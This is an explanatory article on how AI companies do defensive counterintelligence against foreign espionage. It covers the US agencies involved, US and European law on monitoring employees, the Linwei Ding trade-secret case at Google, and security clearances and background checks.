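# What private AI companies can and cannot do in counterintelligence

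## Counterintelligence, and why AI companies have to do some of it themselves

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, blocking and misleading foreign intelligence services, such as China's Ministry of State Security, and the people who work on their behalf. Governments do most of this work, and they can tap telephones, search homes and expel diplomats. Companies that build advanced AI do some of it themselves because they hold secrets that states want and no agency is responsible for guarding those secrets. A company's powers are roughly limited to those of an employer. It can monitor its own systems, decide whom to hire and dismiss people it no longer trusts.

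### The defensive half and the offensive half

US law defines counterintelligence in two ways, and the difference is a fair guide to what a company can attempt. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2023), counterintelligence means gathering information and acting "to protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar activities by foreign powers. Since its 2008 amendment, the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which governs the intelligence agencies, has defined it more broadly, as gathering information and acting to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" those activities.

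Protecting and identifying make up the defensive half, which means securing secrets and finding any insider who is passing them on. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems or premises, whether or not they misuse it, so nearly all insiders are innocent. The other three verbs describe the offensive half, which targets the foreign service itself. An agency may turn a spy into a double agent, feed false material to the spy's handlers, or leave a network in place for years to map it. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR in *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) that the best result is sometimes to trace a network to its source, dismantle it and trade the people in it for something more valuable. An AI company has nobody to trade and no authority to run a double agent, so its work is defensive, and it has only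 some of the tools for that.

Counterintelligence also differs from ordinary corporate security in that its aim is to find out whom a person is working for, rather than whether they broke a rule. Security teams check for broken rules using telemetry, the records a company's own systems and buildings produce, such as logins, file access, badge swipes and camera footage. An engineer who takes a work laptop to a café against policy has broken a rule but probably works only for his employer. Another engineer might open only the files his job requires and then describe them over dinner to a generous friend, and his telemetry would show a normal working day. The friend may have spent a year cultivating him, which means gradually building a relationship with an employee in order to obtain secrets or recruit them.

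The most important evidence often lies outside the company's records, in a person's travel, money and friendships. *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (Axios, 2024) reports that, according to the indictment, Google engineer Linwei Ding began stealing AI secrets in 2021, shortly after a Chinese startup offered to make him its chief technology officer. Google could in principle see the copying, but the job offer came from outside the company. A government can have a team follow a suspect around the clock to learn whom he meets, which an employer cannot do. Harding described this surveillance as the normal requirement for a suspected Russian spy and a heavy drain on manpower.

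### What an AI company has to protect

The best-known asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Training methods come next, including the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the record of which experiments failed. These are harder to secure than weights because researchers use them every day and remember much of them.

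Much of this qualifies as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company that gives every employee access to its methods therefore weakens its legal claim to them if they leak.

Thieves may also be able to use stolen AI work quickly. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief with a chipmaker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas AI innovations are code that others can repurpose "pretty rapidly". He is right about code, but training or serving a large model still takes a great many chips.

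A foreign service may instead want to know what the company is planning and what it is telling governments. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Their complaint described the room's confidential business as government engagements, commercial relationships, product plans and strategic decisions. Executives ordinarily discuss all of these, and a company could lose this information even if it kept its weights safe.

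### The agencies and their tasks

Executive Order 12333 divides American counterintelligence by territory. The FBI director coordinates it inside the United States, and the CIA director coordinates it abroad. The CIA may not take on internal security functions. An AI company in San Francisco therefore deals mainly with the FBI, wherever a spy's handlers are.

The FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division watches foreign spies who work out of embassies. It also investigates academics, researchers and private-sector workers who try to steal US technology, whom the bureau calls non-traditional collectors. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2022 that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations open into Chinese efforts to steal information or technology. The FBI can give a company a defensive briefing, which is a government agency's warning to a person or company that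 a foreign service is targeting them. Companies can also refer suspected cases to the FBI.

The bureau still has this role, but since January 2025 it has lost many of the people who filled it. Attorney General Pam Bondi closed its Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, according to The New Republic's *How Kash Patel Wrecked FBI's Ability to Stop an Espionage Attack*. By December 2025 Director Kash Patel had moved nearly a quarter of all agents to immigration enforcement, according to bureau data that Senator Mark Warner obtained and The Bulwark published in *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*. In October 2026 five people familiar with the matter told NPR that counterintelligence squads in many of the 56 field offices had only 50% to 60% of their positions filled, and that several offices had halved their number of squads.

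An FBI spokesperson called this false and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 personnel. Both accounts could be accurate, because the task-force figure includes people from partner agencies and local police and does not show how many squad posts are vacant. NPR's sources, all anonymous, also said the loss of analysts had made it harder to start new investigations. If they are right, the process is now weakest at the stage where a company's referral arrives.

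The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the intelligence community, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) is the director's counterintelligence staff. The NCSC writes the national counterintelligence strategy, ranks the threats, coordinates the agencies and runs outreach to industry and universities. The DNI's office may collect intelligence only openly or from public sources, so the center depends on what other agencies find. Former senior officials told Defense One (2025) that the center keeps agencies that run double agents from working at cross-purposes and assembles the larger picture of an espionage campaign, such as Chinese efforts to recruit technical workers in key industries. A single company that sees one odd approach to one employee cannot see the wider campaign.

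The NCSC has gained duties while its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has shrunk. Defense One (2026) reported that a reorganisation in the summer of 2025 moved many tasks of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had tracked foreign influence on elections, to the NCSC and the National Intelligence Council. ODNI billed the reorganisation as a reduction of nearly 50%, but *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News, 2026) describes a plan to go from 2,000 staff to around 1,300, which is closer to a third.

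More cuts followed in 2026 under an acting director, Bill Pulte. Straight Arrow's *Trump's new intelligence chief starts purge of agency workforce* (2026) reports that he removed about 50 people in June, and that one source expected the NCSC to be among the hardest hit. DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026) reports that Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction on July 28, hours before the vote on his successor, Jay Clayton, and did not disclose how many employees the latest round affected. It is unclear how many of these cuts were in counterintelligence. In September 2026 the NCSC still had its director and still listed the private sector among those it serves.

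Congress considered a much larger change and seems to have dropped it. The House version of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* would have created a National Counterintelligence Center and put the FBI's counterintelligence agents under the DNI. The FBI resisted, and the administration opposed the bill. Frank Montoya, who once held the government's top counterintelligence coordinating post, warned of "a domestic spy agency with even less transparency". When the House passed the final act in December 2025, Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, named other gains and added "We aren't done" (*Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act*, 2025). The NCSC has kept its name and statutory basis, so the old division of labour appears to stand.

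Three more bodies matter to AI companies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, for counterintelligence among other purposes, and so may learn of a plan against a company that has noticed nothing. In 2024 it said that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center was pursuing a new effort with selected AI firms, according to The Washington Times (2025). It also has an Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which a bill that a House committee approved in July 2026 would write into law and expand, as ExecutiveGov reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026).
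- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks. One speaker at a congressional hearing, in Rev's transcript *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, credited it with work on cloud security and AI risk management. That helps against hackers and does little about a recruited employee.
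- The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), at the Pentagon, oversees contractors that hold classified information. It handles facility clearances, the government decisions that a company may receive such information, for which the company needs a government sponsor. Its director, David Cattler, said in August 2025 that he expected to issue more of them as small, innovative firms entered defence work, according to DVIDS, the military's media service, in *DCSA Director* (2025).

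### Why the work falls to the companies

DCSA's remit shows that the older system covers only secrets that belong to the government. Weights that a company trained with its own money for its own products are ordinarily unclassified, and they stay outside that system even if the company holds a clearance for another contract.

This mattered less when much of the most sensitive technology sat in government laboratories, classified programmes and a limited group of defence contractors, as Feith recalled in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. The government was the employer or the customer, so it could make security rules a condition of the work. A commercial AI company can become a leader in its field without accepting such conditions or receiving the attention that came with them.

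A company also cannot insist on the government's help. Executive Order 12333 requires intelligence agencies to consider private companies' information needs "as appropriate", but its closing provisions rule out any right or benefit enforceable against the government. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). This leaves a capability gap between what a foreign intelligence service can do to a company and what the company can lawfully detect or stop by itself.

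### Where the companies started

Some AI companies started out better prepared than others. In March 2024 Axios reported that Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage programmes for years. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official who advised smaller AI firms, said that some of them "just haven't thought about it at all", and that investors' pressure to launch quickly made this worse. He advised firms to start by listing their proprietary data and who can reach it. But even Google's years of investment did not stop Ding, an employee, from taking files for some time before his arrest in March 2024. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

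A harsher account came three months later from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies and had studied the laboratories in coordination with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that laboratory staff worked on their laptops at Starbucks. They also said that one laboratory's security official saw no sign of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. But a thief might not release a model built from stolen work.

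The newspaper got the story third-hand, and Gladstone would not say which laboratories had the problems. The State Department said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. Gladstone later judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. It based this judgment on interviews with researchers, executives, intelligence officers and hackers, so the judgment is informed opinion and does not prove any particular breach.

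The most detailed account, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, concerns OpenAI and draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about their concerns.

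Their main complaint was about access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This makes every recruit more valuable to a foreign intelligence service, since one junior engineer can supply what would otherwise take several well-placed ones. The repository's complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it.

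In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, later gave some board members a memo he titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which is a limited defence if those channels held details about GPT-4.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It said much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor other critical details of its models. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the sources said it had not done before. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, described recent actions as the security programme "doing its job". Outsiders can't easily check the sources' recollections, but one recent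 event supports them. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said three of its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps against similar attacks.

In late October 2026, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic described a less serious loss of some business contact information and basic user account records.

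Both companies have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff. Tighter access controls would slow their work while both are preparing to sell shares to the public. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But in August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of a new internal security effort at OpenAI reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it.

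## Monitoring company systems, buildings and messages

Access controls limit what each employee can reach, and monitoring records what they do with that access. US law lets an employer that has told its staff record almost anything that happens on its own computers and premises, but very little that happens elsewhere. Reviewing records is harder than collecting them. Google logged Linwei Ding's first upload 19 months before anyone there looked at it.

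### What each record can show

A company's telemetry consists of separate records, and each one answers a narrow question about a person.

| Record | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logins | When did this account connect, from which device and roughly where? | Whether its owner was at the keyboard |
| File and code access | Which documents or code did this person open, copy or try to open? | Whether the job called for it |
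| Company devices | What did this person install, delete or plug in? | What they photographed with their own phone |
| Network traffic | Did data leave for an outside service, and how much? | What was in it, if the software cannot recognise the contents |
| Badge swipes | Which doors did this badge open, and when? | Who was holding the badge |
| Cameras | Who came through the door, and with whom? | Anything out of frame, and anything nobody reviews |
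| Internal chat and email | Whom does this person ask about other teams' work? | What they say aloud or on a private app |
| Queries to internal AI tools | What did this person want found, summarised or explained? | Why they wanted it |

These records are more useful in pairs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding describes a Google alert called an "Impossible Location Signal". Google's systems raise it when an employee's badge opens a door in one place while their account connects from another, even though either record alone would look normal.

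Queries to an internal AI assistant are a newer kind of record and can reveal more than a file log. The log shows that an engineer opened a document, while a query may show that he asked for a summary of a project he does not work on. AI agents make the file log harder to interpret, because an agent running under an engineer's login can open thousands of files that he did not choose.

Nobody reads most of this data, so software has to pick out the few events that a person will examine. According to The Wire China, one of Google's logging systems captures about 3 trillion data points a day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records six million events a day. Language models may help with the sorting. OpenAI used its own to trace a device in 2026. But somebody still has to decide what counts as suspicious, and each added rule brings more false alarms.

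### What US law allows an employer

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of a call, an electronic message or a private conversation. Courts generally apply it to messages in transit. Employers rely mainly on two of its exceptions.

Under the provider exception, staff at a company that runs its own email or chat service may intercept messages on it when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the company's rights or property. An investigation into stolen model weights fits that description well, but reading an engineer's messages to learn whether he is unhappy at work probably does not.

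The consent exception is broader. Under federal law one party's consent is enough, unless the person listening means to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Employers obtain consent through a policy that new staff sign and a notice that appears at login, and the wording affects how much monitoring staff have agreed to. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), an employer had told its sales staff that it would monitor their sales calls. A federal appeals court held that this did not mean a saleswoman had agreed to let a supervisor listen to a personal call for longer than it took to find out that it was personal.

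The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, such as last month's email. It forbids unauthorised access to them but exempts access that the service provider has authorised, so a company that runs its own email system can authorise its own access. A federal appeals court applied this exception in *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), where an insurer had searched an agent's email on its own system.

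Much telemetry falls outside both acts because badge swipes, file logs and silent video do not capture the contents of communications. Sound recordings can, so a company that hid a microphone in its own meeting room to catch a suspect would probably need the consent of someone in the conversation.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware also require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. Connecticut waives the notice requirement when an employer has reasonable grounds to believe that an employee is breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence of it. Since 2023, California's privacy act has given employees of larger companies the right to know what personal data their employer collects.

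California also forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the state's supreme court applied that rule to calls with California clients that a brokerage recorded at its office in Georgia. A San Francisco laboratory that records its video meetings therefore needs the agreement of any outsiders who join, whatever its own staff have signed.

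Labour law limits the purposes for which a company may monitor its employees. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees below the rank of supervisor, unionised or not, when they act together over pay or working conditions. An employer may not spy on such activity or appear to do so. A company may search its chat system for the codename of an unreleased model, but searching it for the names of people who signed a petition about working hours would risk a complaint. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, urged a stricter test for intrusive electronic monitoring. Her acting successor withdrew that memo in February 2025, which left the older rule in place.

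### How European law differs

Under American law, the legality of monitoring depends mostly on whether the employer gave notice and owned the system. European courts also consider whether the monitoring was proportionate to a real need, and a signed policy is not enough to show that it was.

The leading case concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer had him open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and then dismissed him. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether the employer had warned him in advance that it might read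 the contents of his messages, what specific reason it had for reading them, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. An American court would probably have given the company's ban much more weight.

Employers in Europe can still monitor staff covertly, but only if they already suspect wrongdoing. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted ten days of hidden filming in a supermarket whose manager already had good reason to suspect serious theft. By that reasoning, an AI company could secretly monitor one suspect for a short time, but it could hardly monitor its whole staff in secret to look for suspects.

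Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer can seldom rely on consent to justify monitoring, because employees are rarely free to refuse. The company must usually show that its legitimate interest outweighs the intrusion, and it must assess the risks before it begins systematic monitoring. In Germany, a company with a works council also needs the council's agreement before it installs a system that can track employees' behaviour.

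Britain kept its own version of the GDPR and remains bound by the European Court of Human Rights. British regulations from 2018 let a business intercept communications on its own systems to detect crime or unauthorised use, if it has made all reasonable efforts to tell users it may do so. A laboratory with offices in San Francisco, London and Munich therefore can't simply apply its American monitoring policy to everyone.

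### Where the company's view stops

The law follows the account and the property, and an employee's private life mostly runs on accounts and property of his own.

**Personal phones.** A company can keep phones out of sensitive rooms and require management software on any phone that handles work email. That software normally covers the work apps, and the employer cannot read private messages on the same phone.

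**Private accounts.** Owning a work computer does not entitle an employer to open an employee's private accounts. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a New York employer read a former employee's Hotmail account using a password he had left saved on a work computer. A federal court found that this broke the Stored Communications Act, because Microsoft provided the service and the employer had no authority over it. California also bars employers from demanding personal social media passwords, although they may ask for posts relevant to a misconduct investigation.

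**Homes.** A company may ask for its equipment back. Google's security staff collected Ding's work laptop and phone from his house on January 4, 2024, but they had no power to search the house.

**Bank and telephone records.** An employer can't compel a bank or phone company to hand over someone's records, and obtaining them by deception is a federal crime. In the best-known case, which came to light in 2006, Hewlett-Packard's investigators posed as directors and journalists to get their phone records while looking for the source of boardroom leaks. The company paid California $14.5 million to settle, and Congress passed a law aimed at the practice.

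A company can get some of this material by suing. A judge in a trade-secret case can order an employee to produce devices and messages, but the employee learns from the lawsuit that he is a suspect. In extraordinary circumstances, federal law also lets a court order a seizure without warning, which law enforcement officers carry out. Anyone can use public sources such as social media posts, company registers and conference programmes.

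### What the government can obtain, and what it must show

The government can exceed each of these limits, but it needs a different justification for each instrument it uses. The usual standard is probable cause, which means a fair probability based on facts.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | A senior FBI official, with no judge | That the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying | Subscriber details, telephone billing records, and bank and credit records, but no contents of messages |
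| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe that a particular place or account holds evidence of a crime | Homes, devices and the stored contents of private accounts |
| Wiretap order | A judge, after a senior Justice Department official has approved the request | Probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime and that the intercepted communications will concern it, and that ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail or be too dangerous | Live calls and messages for up to 30 days, with renewals |
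| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the line, account or place in question | Live communications or secret searches, for up to 90 days at a time in the case of live surveillance of US citizens and permanent residents |

A national security letter is the easiest of these to issue and provides the least information. It can help the FBI learn, for example, that an engineer has received unexplained money transfers or calls a number linked to a consulate. The FBI can also forbid the recipient to tell anyone about the letter, although the recipient may ask a court to review that order.

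A search warrant is suited to a theft that has already happened, and a wiretap order to one in progress. Both trade-secret theft and economic espionage qualify for a wiretap order, but it takes longer to obtain than a search warrant because investigators must show that ordinary methods would fail.

FISA was written for counterintelligence, and its test depends more on the target's allegiance than on whether he has completed a crime. If the target is a citizen or permanent resident, the government must ordinarily show that he is knowingly and secretly gathering intelligence for a foreign power, in a way that breaks or may break the criminal law. An engineer who steals files for his own startup in Shanghai may be guilty of theft without meeting that test. Section 702 of the act covers foreigners abroad and has mattered to companies mainly as a source of warnings.

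### Chatbot conversations of employees and their relatives

AI companies are unusual in that a suspect may also be a customer. Their engineers and the engineers' families use the public chatbot at home. If an engineer's wife asks it how to report a large gift from a foreign business contact, the company holds that conversation, and a counterintelligence team would want to see it.

Monitoring an employee's queries on a work account raises few problems, because he signed a monitoring policy that covers them. Monitoring his personal account raises more, and a relative has agreed only to the terms that every customer accepts.

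The Stored Communications Act does not prevent a provider from reading what is stored on its own service, but privacy law and the provider's own promises limit what it can do. AI companies already review some conversations for abuse, and their terms allow it. Searching the customer database for an employee's family serves a different purpose, and if the privacy policy does not cover it, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the search as deceptive. In Europe, a company would also have to justify the new purpose under the GDPR.

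In 2012, Microsoft investigated a leak of its software by reading the Hotmail account of a blogger who had received it, and identified an employee as the source. Its terms of service allowed this, but customers objected when the search became public in 2014. Microsoft then said it would refer such cases to law enforcement instead of inspecting customers' private content itself.

If the Stored Communications Act applies, a company that serves the public may disclose the contents of messages only in listed circumstances, such as with the user's consent, to protect the company's own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The property exception might cover a theft of the company's own secrets, but applying it to a relative's conversations that merely look suspicious would be hard to justify.

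It is unsettled whether the act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it in 1986 for services that carry messages between people and for services that store or process customers' data. A chatbot user sends nothing to another person, and a court might treat the AI company as the recipient, which is free to disclose what it receives. The provisions on data processing seem to fit better, but they protect the contents of customers' data only if the provider may not use them for anything beyond storage and processing, and some AI companies train their models on customers' conversations.

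On December 3, 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, wrote that OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT", according to Global News. The province of British Columbia, a school district and private plaintiffs had sued OpenAI over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, that killed eight people. OpenAI wanted to keep ChatGPT conversations quoted in the lawsuits under seal. Infobae reports that OpenAI relied on a Canadian police investigation, the Stored Communications Act and British Columbia's privacy law, and that Corley rejected all three arguments.

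The ruling is narrow. Corley found that OpenAI had failed to prove its point. She did not hold that the act never covers a chatbot, and other judges may disagree with her. The dispute was about the public's right to see court records, and the plaintiffs already had the conversations. She ordered the complaints into the public record by December 8, except for weapons instructions and one name, and gave the parties a week to discuss which parts of the complete logs to redact. The ruling does not decide whether a company may search a relative's account or send what it finds to the FBI.

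If other courts conclude that the act does not apply, companies would have more freedom to hand over conversations voluntarily, and customers would depend on contracts and privacy law for protection. The FBI might also be unable to use the relevant national security letters, which cover only providers of electronic communication services.

In the case behind the lawsuits, OpenAI closed the attacker's first account in June 2025 for violent content but did not tell the police, because it saw no "imminent and credible" risk. It has since said that it would improve its referrals. Stolen secrets rarely meet a threshold of that kind, because it concerns danger to life. In an espionage case, it is safer for the company to preserve the records and let the FBI seek a warrant.

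### Linwei Ding at Google

Google and the FBI took roughly that course with Ding's private accounts, although Google did so late. Ding joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he was allowed to see the documents he later copied. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google account from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023, although Axios dated the start to 2021. The Chinese startup first emailed him about its job offer in June 2022, after the uploads had begun, but The Wire China reports that he had spoken to its chairman in May. He transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

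Google had most of the monitoring tools a company could want. The indictment lists badge readers, cameras at most entrances, logs of file transfers to outside services, and a database of badge, login and location records that software and analysts regularly reviewed. The system recorded Ding's uploads without flagging them. Matt Linton, a Google security employee, testified that Ding had copied the material in a way that removed the information the software used to recognise it.

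More warning signs appeared in 2023. The Wire China reports that in August Ding uploaded a product video from his work computer to his personal account and that, according to the logs, an executive of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator, opened it three days later. Prosecutors said the video showed Google's technology. On November 24 Ding presented his own company, Zhisuan, at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. The incubator published his biography the next day, and by then anyone could find part of the evidence by searching for his name in Chinese.

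Google first noticed Ding's uploads in early December 2023, when he uploaded 66 more files. Some contained information about employees, and investigators thought he might be planning to recruit colleagues for a new job. On December 8 one of them questioned him by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case, although nobody had searched Ding's earlier uploads.

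Ding took that call in China, where it was one in the morning. Google's badge records placed him at his California office that same day because another employee was scanning his badge for him. His laptop's network address should have shown that he was abroad. The Impossible Location Signal was supposed to catch this mismatch, but no alert followed.

Around December 29, three days after Ding resigned, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Its security staff cut off his network access within about an hour. They then searched his upload history and found the transfers that had begun in May 2022. Footage from the building's entrance showed the other employee using Ding's badge on December 4, 6 and 8. Ding's laptop was still logging his activity the next morning, when he deleted thousands of files before Google locked the machine.

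Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". This seems harsh on the missed uploads, since Ding's job gave him a reason to open the documents and his method defeated the software. Google's failure to notice that his laptop was in China while his badge was being scanned in California is harder to excuse. The employee who scanned the badge testified that colleagues often did this for one another after Google began requiring office attendance, so badge data alone had become unreliable, but the mismatch with the laptop's location should still have stood out.

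#### What the FBI added

Google referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents discovered that Ding had bought a one-way ticket to Beijing three weeks earlier for a flight on January 7. Google had not known about the ticket, and an employer has no right to see airline bookings. The agents obtained a warrant, searched his home on January 6 and seized his devices and passport.

Google's own network logs showed that files had left, but the FBI got the contents of his two personal accounts through a judge, under a second warrant on January 13. The larger account held more than 1,000 files of confidential Google material. Google ran the service that hosted the accounts, so it was both the company whose files were taken and the suspect's service provider. An AI company has the same two roles when someone suspected of taking its files uses its chatbot.

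The trial evidence also included Ding's messages on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service outside Google's control. They showed he had been in touch with a recruiter since August 2020, almost two years before the first upload. In August 2022 the startup's chairman asked him to tell its software team about Google's internal document library. An employer's monitoring would not normally capture such messages. The judge excluded the FBI's interview with Ding from the trial because agents had not read him his rights.

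#### The outcome

Ding's lawyers argued that he had kept notes for his own career and that the documents were not valuable trade secrets. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone. The indictment also cited Google's badges, cameras and logs as the reasonable protective steps that trade-secret law requires. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

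On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven counts of economic espionage of which he had been convicted. Chhabria had ruled before the trial that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. But the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". The evidence did not show that he had wanted this when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

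The way prosecutors argued the case contributed to this result, and a different approach might have changed it. Ding downloaded the files again in December 2023, after he had begun seeking Chinese state partners, but Chhabria said at a hearing that prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

The theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed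 sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to the country's progress in AI.

The weak link to the Chinese state would also have limited the FBI earlier. Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so a FISA order would have required probable cause that he was knowingly working for a foreign power. The trial evidence suggests that this would have been hard to show. A search warrant required only probable cause of a crime, and Google's upload logs were good evidence of theft. If Google's investigator had searched back through those logs on December 8, the FBI could have had weeks to prepare instead of a day. However, Ding was in China at the time and might have stayed there.

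## Checking people before and after they are hired

Linwei Ding's earliest known contact with a recruiter came after Google had hired him, so even a perfect check at hiring would probably have found nothing. The US government deals with this problem by checking people for as long as they hold its secrets, using records that no company can see. An employer can ask some of the same questions but can verify few of the answers. The law also limits how an employer may use an employee's nationality, the fact that interests many officials most.

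### How a security clearance works

A person can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor with a facility clearance, sponsors them for work that requires one. An AI company therefore can't put the team that handles its model weights through the process just to vet them. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, also ordinarily reserves clearances for US citizens.

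Applicants start with a questionnaire, long known as Standard Form 86, which runs to more than 100 pages. It covers ten years of homes and jobs, as well as debts, drug use and police records. Much of it concerns other countries. Applicants list the citizenship of their parents, siblings, spouse and in-laws, their close foreign contacts and foreign travel over the past seven years, and any property or business abroad. A deliberate lie on the form is a federal crime. Applicants also sign releases that let investigators collect records about them.

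DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees cleared contractors, carries out most security clearance investigations. For a Secret clearance, it mainly checks records, including FBI files, fingerprints, local police records and credit history. For Top Secret, an investigator also interviews the applicant and talks to neighbours, colleagues and former spouses, including some the applicant did not suggest. The CIA and NSA add a polygraph.

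Adjudicators then weigh the results against thirteen guidelines. Guideline B, on foreign influence, matters most for counterintelligence. Under it, adjudicators assess whether a person's foreign relatives, friends or property create a heightened risk that someone could manipulate, pressure or coerce them. They consider how close the tie is, what the relative does and whether the country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets. A mother in Toronto would rarely matter, while a brother in a Chinese ministry could lead to a denial. Deep and long-standing ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour, but adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

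Guideline B concerns an applicant's foreign ties and only incidentally their citizenship. Ordinary applicants are all U.S. citizens, and one born in Ohio can fail because of a business partner in Moscow.

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years, which left long gaps. Continuous vetting has largely replaced that schedule. Automated checks search criminal, financial, terrorism and travel records and alert DCSA when something new appears, such as an arrest or an unexplained money transfer.

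A 2017 directive also requires clearance holders to report personal foreign travel in advance, any contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or obligation. Under these rules, Ding would have had to declare his trips to China and his job offer from a Chinese startup. He might have lied, as he did to Google's investigator, but border records could have exposed undeclared travel.

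The system still misses people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 to 1994, passed two polygraphs during that time, and the agency was slow to ask where he got the cash to buy a house.

### What an employer can check

A company usually buys its background checks from a specialist firm, so the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies. The company must tell the candidate about the check in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy, so a candidate with something to hide learns what the company found.

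California adds limits of its own:

- A company with five or more employees may not ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer, and it must then consider how each conviction bears on the job.
- Background-check firms generally may not report convictions more than seven years old.
- Employers may not use most arrests that never led to a conviction.
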